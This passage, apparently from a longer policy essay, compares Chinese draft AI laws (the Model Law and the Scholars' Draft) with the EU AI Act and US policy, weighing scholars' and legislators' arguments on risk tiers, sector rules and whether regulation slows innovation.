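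A permit is also more demanding than the self-assessment that the EU accepts for most high-risk uses. A company with a system on the negative list would need the government's approval, possibly before development began. According to DigiChina, Version 1.0 also called for a yearly "social responsibility report" on foundation models from an independent body made up mostly of outsiders.

Zhou also describes special AI zones in which a city would have more freedom to govern AI, tax credits for spending on safety, and lighter personal-information duties for companies developing foundation models. Open-source developers could have their liability reduced or cancelled under certain conditions. This protection is narrower than the blanket exemption in the Scholars' Draft.

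The drafts also differ over who should enforce the law. The Model Law would create a single AI authority, because Zhou fears that several regulators would otherwise supervise the same company. The Scholars' Draft leaves supervision with existing departments and adds a body to coordinate them. In *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues call the Model Law centralised and precautionary and the Scholars' Draft flexible and tiered, although several of them are listed among the drafters of the Model Law's latest version. Their description of the Model Law fits its single authority and permits, but leaves out that it would excuse many companies from filing.

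Version 2.0 came out on 16 April 2024. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and some of them advise the government on AI legislation. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported new provisions on training data, ownership of AI output and open-source communities.

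Version 3.0 followed on 29 March 2025, as Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025) ("A new approach to AI for good") reported. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, keeps the negative list and adds protection for whistleblowers, rights for end users and a "safe harbour" that limits the liability of generative AI providers. It would also require new and existing rules to pass a check on whether they still fit the technology.

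It can take years for a law to follow such a draft. According to DigiChina, scholars at the same academy drafted a personal information law for the government in 2005. The project then stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

### One hiring tool under three laws

A company might sell software that ranks job applicants, and an employer might use it to reject most of them before anyone reads their CVs.

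| | EU AI Act | Scholars' Draft | Model Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | High-risk, because recruitment is on the Act's list | Critical only if the regulator finds a significant impact on personal rights | Depends on the negative list |
| Before sale | Provider meets the high-risk requirements, checks its own compliance and registers | Provider assesses risks, including bias | Permit if on the list; otherwise no permit |
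| Extra duties | Monitoring, incident reports, human oversight | If critical: registration, yearly assessment, safety body | If off the list: filing above the user threshold |
| Rejected applicant | Can ask the employer for an explanation | Can ask the provider for an explanation and a new decision with human involvement | Relies mainly on the provider's general duties of fairness and explainability |

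The EU gives the clearest answer, although its high-risk duties are limited and do not yet apply. According to the introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights when they use high-risk systems, as must anyone who uses such systems to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. A private employer screening CVs would not normally have to make this assessment.

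Under the Scholars' Draft, much depends on how the regulator interprets "dignity". Systematic discrimination against older applicants surely violates it, but a single rejection might not seem significant enough. However, the draft requires developers and providers to avoid discrimination by age, gender, ethnicity, faith, region and economic capacity, whether or not the system is critical.

Under the draft, anyone whose interests AI may significantly affect could refuse a decision made by AI alone and have people take part in a new one. The AI Act has no such right, though EU data protection law contains something close to it. But the applicant would have to send the request to the AI provider, in this case the software company, which does not decide whom to hire. A separate article on workers requires employers to explain their use of AI when they sign a labour contract and forbids them to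 punish or dismiss people based on AI alone, but this does not help a rejected applicant, who never signs a contract.

The Model Law gives the widest range of outcomes. If recruitment is on the negative list, the tool needs a permit, a stricter requirement than EU law imposes. If it is not on the list, the number of users matters, and so does how regulators count them. If fifty employers use the tool to sort a million people and only the employers count as users, the company may never have to file, though it would still have general duties of fairness, explainability and safety.

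### What the drafters take from Europe and America

In the symposium, Cheng Ying uses foreign law to argue for narrow regulation. Cheng cites the EU's focus on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Cheng also reads President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as requiring disclosure only for models more capable than GPT-4 and largely exempting those already on the market. Cheng reasons that if even these governments concentrate on a few systems, China should not slow its own efforts to catch up by regulating all AI alike. Cheng wants the law to define high-risk AI and foundation models by their use, ability and number of users, and to relax the rules for the rest.

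President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the American half of the comparison is out of date, but the European half still holds. Although the revocation removes a precedent for narrow duties, it doesn't support imposing broader ones.

Two months earlier, Cheng had described the EU quite differently, telling Global Times that it had strayed from industrial practice and followed a traditional model of comprehensive and strict government regulation. Both descriptions fit parts of the Act. Cheng treats the Act as a warning when presenting a Chinese alternative and as a precedent when asking for fewer duties, but never says how much of its high-risk regime China should keep.

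The comparison is more useful on the treatment of small companies. The EU gives them easier access to sandboxes and lower assessment fees, and the American order promised funding, shared technology and help with recruitment. Cheng reports that small Chinese AI firms generally know little about the current rules, and warns that imposing the same duties on all firms could favor large competitors. Simpler filing, with fewer items to register, would be a modest remedy that fits either draft.

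Cheng's reading of EU law is less precise on data. Cheng says companies in an EU sandbox may, without users' consent, train AI on personal data collected for other lawful purposes, but omits that the Act limits this to certain public-interest projects. Cheng also suggested to Global Times that the Act ignores the rational use of data, but it sets quality requirements for the training data of high-risk systems.

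Germany, Britain and South Korea have passed separate laws on self-driving vehicles. Zheng Zhifeng, also a co-author of the Scholars' Draft, concludes in the symposium that a general AI law should leave gaps for such legislation to fill. The Scholars' Draft therefore has short articles on nine settings or kinds of AI, from courts and medicine to social credit. In medicine, AI decisions may serve only as a reference. These articles bring the draft closer to Ding's scenario-based regulation than its form as a single general statute might suggest.

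### Safety and the reach of the law

Yang Jianjun, of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, gives safety far more weight than Zhang does, although both worked on the Scholars' Draft. In the symposium, Yang accepts that overly strict control could stifle the technology, but wants the law to include safety in its aims, principles and detailed rules. Yang argues that an AI law should protect national security, innovation and personal privacy at the same time. Yang would bar the use of faces or fingerprints to evaluate people, and prevent social scoring and the monitoring of emotions at work and in education.

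These proposals are similar to the EU's list of prohibited practices. Yang urges Chinese lawmakers to pay close attention to the Act's strict controls on face recognition in public places, and cites France's rule that processing biometric data without consent requires legal authority. Britain applies its equality and human rights laws even to police use of face recognition, and IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition software.

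Little of this reached the Scholars' Draft, which has no general list of prohibited AI. It allows biometric recognition for a specific and sufficiently necessary purpose, with strict protection, and gives priority to other methods that work as well. An office would struggle to justify scanning faces at the door if entry cards worked as well, but police looking for one face in a crowd could justify it much more easily because cards would not help them. The EU Act bans most real-time biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. The Scholars' Draft also permits AI social credit scoring if it does not infringe equal access to public services or other lawful rights.

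Han Xuzhi wants Chinese law to cover AI from development through to use, as China's data laws already do for data. The EU Act applies mainly when a company puts a system on the market or into service, which Han considers a suitable limit for product liability but not for regulating technology. The Scholars' Draft also covers AI from development through to use, with duties for developers on data quality, security and records.

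This reaches further than the EU Act, but Han narrows the gap by exempting pure research, so that university laboratories need not carry out risk assessments. Development is still covered if it aims at a product or service for other people. EU law also covers how a company built a high-risk system, including the data it used, once the system is ready for sale. The difference matters most while the hiring company is still building its software, because a Chinese regulator could inspect the work before most of the EU Act's duties began.

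## Sector rules first, and whether the EU Act slows innovation

Some Chinese scholars see no need to pass one of these drafts soon. In an interview with Legal Daily, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, said China should keep making rules for particular sectors and pass a comprehensive law "once the necessary conditions are in place". The quotation is from excerpts in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which merge the two scholars' answers into one text.

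### The case for waiting

Zhi and Dai argue that risks differ so much between industries that a single law for all of them would be too general. Sector rules can be more precise, and legislators can learn what works from court cases, local laws and pilot schemes before they write a national law.

They do not name the conditions for moving on to a general law. For the next three to five years they want clear rules on training data, data ownership and trading, and liability for harm caused by AI. They would also raise the existing rules on algorithm registration and security assessment to a higher legal rank. Most of these rules would apply across sectors. For example, a hospital and a bank that buy the same model both need to know who pays if it fails. Ministries cannot settle such questions alone, because China's Legislation Law reserves the basic institutions of civil law for national statutes.

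The legislature could still do this without an AI law, by changing the statutes it already has. *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (2024) ("The position of China's AI legislation") recommends amending, repealing and reinterpreting existing laws in small, quick steps, because a one-size-fits-all statute could do damage that is hard to repair. It also argues that regulating AI partly as a form of online content, as China does, is a poor fit for a technology with so many industrial uses.

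Wang Yi, who wants a dedicated AI law, replies that scattered rules leave some matters uncovered and regulate others more than once. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, has no AI rules of its own, while an AI companion for teenagers falls under the rules for generative AI, labelling and human-like chatbots.

Zhang Linghan, who co-wrote the Scholars' Draft, now also praises the piecemeal method. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang (2026) reviews China's rules, from those on recommendation algorithms to those on AI companions, and finds that each responded to a problem that was already visible. Zhang suggests that effective governance may depend less on "a unified grand design" than on reacting to risks and refining its tools.

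Zhang argued for a general AI law in 2024, but supporting narrow rules now is consistent with wanting a general law later. Zhang ends the essay by calling the present approach a transition to a more comprehensive, higher-level framework, and also wrote in the 2024 article that lawmakers should improve the system step by step.

The essay is harder to reconcile with the Scholars' Draft. In the essay, Zhang praises rules that respond to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios", but the draft would require risk assessments before launch and put extra duties on large foundation models before they had caused any harm. Zhang wrote the essay in English for a state newspaper's think tank, where explaining Chinese policy to foreigners may have mattered more than pressing for changes to it.

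The speed of the targeted rules varies too. The generative AI measures took about three months from the first public draft to the final text. The deepfake rules took much longer. Emmie Hine, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, traces them to a face-swapping video that spread widely in 2019, and they came into force only in 2023. When a regulator waits for visible harm, some people are harmed before the rules arrive. Hine adds that the rules on recommendation algorithms followed public anger over delivery riders who took risks in traffic to meet deadlines set by algorithms.

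### Yao Xu and the lesson of the GDPR

Yao Xu, a governance researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, bases the case for waiting on Europe's experience with data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became the model for privacy laws around the world. In Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), a translated magazine interview, Yao says this happened because the GDPR came first, when almost no country had mature rules of its own, and because it held the moral high ground.

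The countries that copied the GDPR needed three or four years to pass their own laws. By then, Yao says, Europe had begun to see the limits of its rules, and the other countries' new laws left little room for adjustment. AI changes faster than data processing did, so a copied AI law could be out of date even sooner. Yao therefore doesn't expect countries to copy the AI Act wholesale as they did the GDPR, and calls the EU's trouble implementing the Act's high-risk rules a cautionary example.

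Yao says that the EU fell behind in the digital economy from the moment the GDPR took effect, which Yao dates to 2016. The GDPR entered into force that year, but companies did not have to comply until May 2018. Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent were giants well before either date. The GDPR may have made it harder for European companies to catch up, but it cannot explain why they were already so far behind.

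The point about timing still holds after the correction. China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in 2021, and the EU did not propose substantial cuts to the GDPR until 2025. But Yao does not show that laws modeled on the GDPR did any harm. A country might still want to keep its privacy law after the EU has cut back the GDPR.

Yao still thinks the AI Act's risk tiers are "worth trying". Yao suggests that China test them within its existing rules and change them quickly if they fail, an approach Yao calls "moving fast in small steps". Filing would be an obvious place to start, since nearly 800 models have been through it and Yao thinks it is time to discuss whether it needs reform. Regulators could, for instance, spare low-risk services most of the paperwork and see what happens.

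The EU has had the most trouble with the Act's high-risk tier, but it has kept the tier and postponed the duties attached to it. China could also sort AI systems by risk without adopting the EU's long list of requirements for high-risk systems.

### Three models of regulation

In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* ("Paternal control, night-watchman care and companion-style supervision"), Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), both at Peking University's law school, sort AI regulation into three types and, unusually, put Britain and China in the same one.

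| | EU: paternal control | United States: night-watchman care | China and Britain: companion-style supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | One binding law for all sectors | Existing laws, voluntary federal guidance, state laws | Binding rules for particular fields, plus guidance |
| Regulators | New EU bodies alongside national authorities | Existing agencies, each in its own field | Existing agencies, with one in the lead |
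| Main point of control | Before sale | After something goes wrong | While the service is running |

The word "companion" (伴侣) comes from companionate marriage. The government supports companies with money and policy while supervising them closely, but Ling and Ma stress that this does not make the two sides equals. In China, the internet regulator leads. Ling and Ma see the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection authority, as having that role in Britain, where it fills gaps between other regulators. Both countries write binding rules for individual sectors, such as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024.

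Ling and Ma write that countries with ambitions in AI tend to prefer the companion type, which comes close to a recommendation, although they say they do not mean to rank the models. They also say that European developers face high compliance costs but get clear rules and public funding in return.

Yao objects to such labels in general because a law may seem strict or lenient at any one moment, but governments, companies and the public keep bargaining over it, and the balance shifts with each country's strength. The three models do overlap. Ling and Ma describe several Chinese rules as a system of advance permission for high-risk AI and compare the mandatory security assessments to the EU's methods. The EU also spends heavily on AI research and testing centres, much as a "companion" would.

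Shen Wei and Chenxu Anli use the same three-way split but list weaknesses as well as strengths. They describe the EU's law as systematic but slow to adapt, American policy as open to innovation but neglectful of risk, and China's approach as quick to respond but not very systematic. They also find similarities among the three, since China's algorithm rules already call for grading services and the American state of Colorado passed a law in 2024 against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions. The labels help describe how a law starts, but they are a poor guide to whether China could use one of its parts.

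### American policy since 2025

The American model has changed the most since Chinese scholars began citing it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety and, three days later, ordered a plan for keeping America's lead in AI. Ling and Ma, writing that spring, thought this changed very little in practice. Federal agencies kept applying existing laws, and the binding new rules came from the states.

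In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework under which, according to Fudan University, Congress would override state regulation of AI development and stop states from penalising developers when other people misuse their models. If Congress adopted it, the night-watchman model would lose much of its local law-making, which Ling and Ma count among the model's main features.

Yao doubts that other countries will copy the framework. It has divided Republicans, some of whom defend states' powers, and California has resisted it. Few countries also combine such a strong AI industry with a federal system. Yao finds the protection for developers less remarkable, because no country makes the developer of a foundation model liable without limit for everything others do with it.

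Yao also points out that American technology companies grew fastest under Democratic presidents, who were more willing to use antitrust law against them. This weakens the claim that the American industry leads because governments left it alone, though it does not prove that antitrust law helped.

### What the EU Act can have caused so far

The claim that the AI Act slows innovation is hard to test because the high-risk duties, which make up most of the law, do not yet apply. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products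 such as medical devices. The amendment also tightened the Act by banning apps that make fake nude images of people.

The data part of the Omnibus is a separate 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR and other data laws, partly to make it easier to train AI on personal data. The introduction to Yao's interview refers to this part when it describes the EU as relaxing the rules on training data. The proposal shows that the EU is worried about its privacy law, but gives little evidence of whether risk tiers work.

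Duties that do not yet apply can still influence what a company does, although they cannot have led to fines or the loss of a certificate. Since the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a start-up might have decided against building recruitment software because of the coming requirements, or an investor might have backed an American rival instead. Companies may also have spent money preparing. Such effects are plausible but hard to measure, because nobody keeps a record of the products companies decided not to build.

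The usual figures for compliance costs are forecasts from 2021, based on the Commission's first proposal. A study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, took an imaginary AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. The researchers listed the tasks that each requirement would add, estimated the hours and multiplied them by wages. The total was about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost, for a company that did none of this work already. A company without a quality management system would also have to set one up, which would cost €193,000 to €330,000.

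The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the study to predict that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce European AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS researchers objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small share of the market, and only to companies starting from nothing. They were right about the arithmetic, though neither estimate is based on what companies have spent. Their figures still give small companies reason to worry, because a quality management system could cost more than a company's only product. The final Act lets the smallest firms use a simplified system.

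Yao cites the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, as a sign of how anxious Europe has become. Draghi blames regulation, including overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act. But his report came out in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force and before any of its duties applied, so the weakness he describes must have older causes. He puts venture capital investment in AI in 2023 at about $8 billion in the EU, $15 billion in China and $68 billion in the United States. He also mentions expensive energy and national rules that still divide the single market, and finds that many promising European companies move abroad to find capital.

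China had no comprehensive AI law in 2023, yet it attracted less than a quarter as much investment as the United States. Access to capital and the size of the home market explain Europe's position at least as well as the EU Act, which had not yet been passed.

Researchers have firmer evidence on the GDPR, which has applied for longer. Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the regulation drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half after it began to apply. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or careless with data, but such a large drop in new apps suggests that the regulation slowed innovation. This supports Chinese critics of EU regulation better than anything yet known about the AI Act, although a law on personal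 data applies to nearly every app and the AI Act's high-risk tier would cover far fewer products.

### Clear rules and lenient rules

Yao rejects the idea that regulation and development are opposites. Companies learn from rules what they must not do and what they may safely invest in, and this certainty can encourage innovation.

China's experience partly supports this. Between 2020 and 2022 the government punished its large technology companies in a sudden campaign. Angela Huyue Zhang writes in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the erratic policy unnerved investors and discouraged companies from entering the consumer technology business. A predictable law, even a strict one, might have done less damage.

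But if uncertainty is the problem, Yao's argument also counts against delaying a general law. A company that faces new interim measures every year or so cannot know what the next ones will require, and a general law would at least fix the principles. The EU's comprehensive law has not provided much certainty either, because the EU changed the timetable days before the main duties were due.

Angela Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, is more worried about rules that are too lenient. Zhang argues that China strictly controls information but is friendly to the AI industry in most other respects. The state makes policy for AI companies, invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to regulate them firmly. Zhang thinks this may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones, but warns that harm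 could build up unnoticed and might be too late to reverse by the time senior officials saw its full extent.

That advantage has probably shrunk since 2024, because Washington has loosened its policy and the EU has delayed its duties for high-risk systems. The warning about accidents is still a prediction, but it points to a gap in the case for sector rules. Zhi and Dai would learn from courts and pilot schemes, which work well for frequent, visible harm, such as a cloned voice in an advertisement, but much less well for a rare failure that affects many people at once.

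Hine compares China's tough written rules with its patchy enforcement and concludes that regulation neither necessarily stifles innovation nor automatically creates it. Regulators unofficially eased the licensing of generative AI, and China has meanwhile produced 40% of the world's AI patent filings. But patent filings are a rough measure of innovation, and because officials do not fully enforce the rules, China's record cannot show how strict enforcement would affect innovation. Hine advises the EU to help small companies comply and to give start-ups access to computing power.

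### What legislators have said about the EU model

A few officials in the national legislature have expressed views close to those of the scholars who want to wait. Zhou Guangquan is vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) and heads Tsinghua University's law school. MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025) reported that Zhou told a forum in Beijing that AI needed regulation but a comprehensive law was not urgent, and that he was reluctant to draw on the EU's risk-based approach for a future Chinese law.

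Wang Hongyu works in the research office of the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, which helps to prepare laws. Wang gave a keynote speech on the AI law at a conference on internet law in Beijing on 11 July 2024, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Wang called for a cautious, phased approach and wanted to balance industry's needs with international competitiveness, according to MLex's *Top Chinese legislative official calls for cautious, phased approach to AI law* (2024). Wang developed the speech into an article for the journal Studies on Intelligent Society. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) found new priorities in the article but also continuity with earlier official thinking.

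Zhou's remark comments more directly on the EU model. A "phased" or "tailored" law could still contain risk tiers, as Yao's proposal does. Both officials spoke or wrote under their own names, and neither can commit the Standing Committee.

Zhou's reluctance matches Ding Xiaodong's criticism of the tiers, which was published the year before. Ding may have influenced Zhou, but Zhou is also a law professor and could have reached the same view independently. Scholars also take ideas from officials. The best-known phrase in Zhang Linghan's argument for a development-oriented law came from the premier. Both groups also face the same pressures. MLex (2025) linked the legislature's caution that spring to industry's calls for growth and to technological rivalry with the United States, and scholars give the same two reasons for a light law. Better evidence of scholars' influence would be a provision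 that closely follows one of their drafts, or an official explanation of a bill that cites their work, but neither can be public until the government releases a text.
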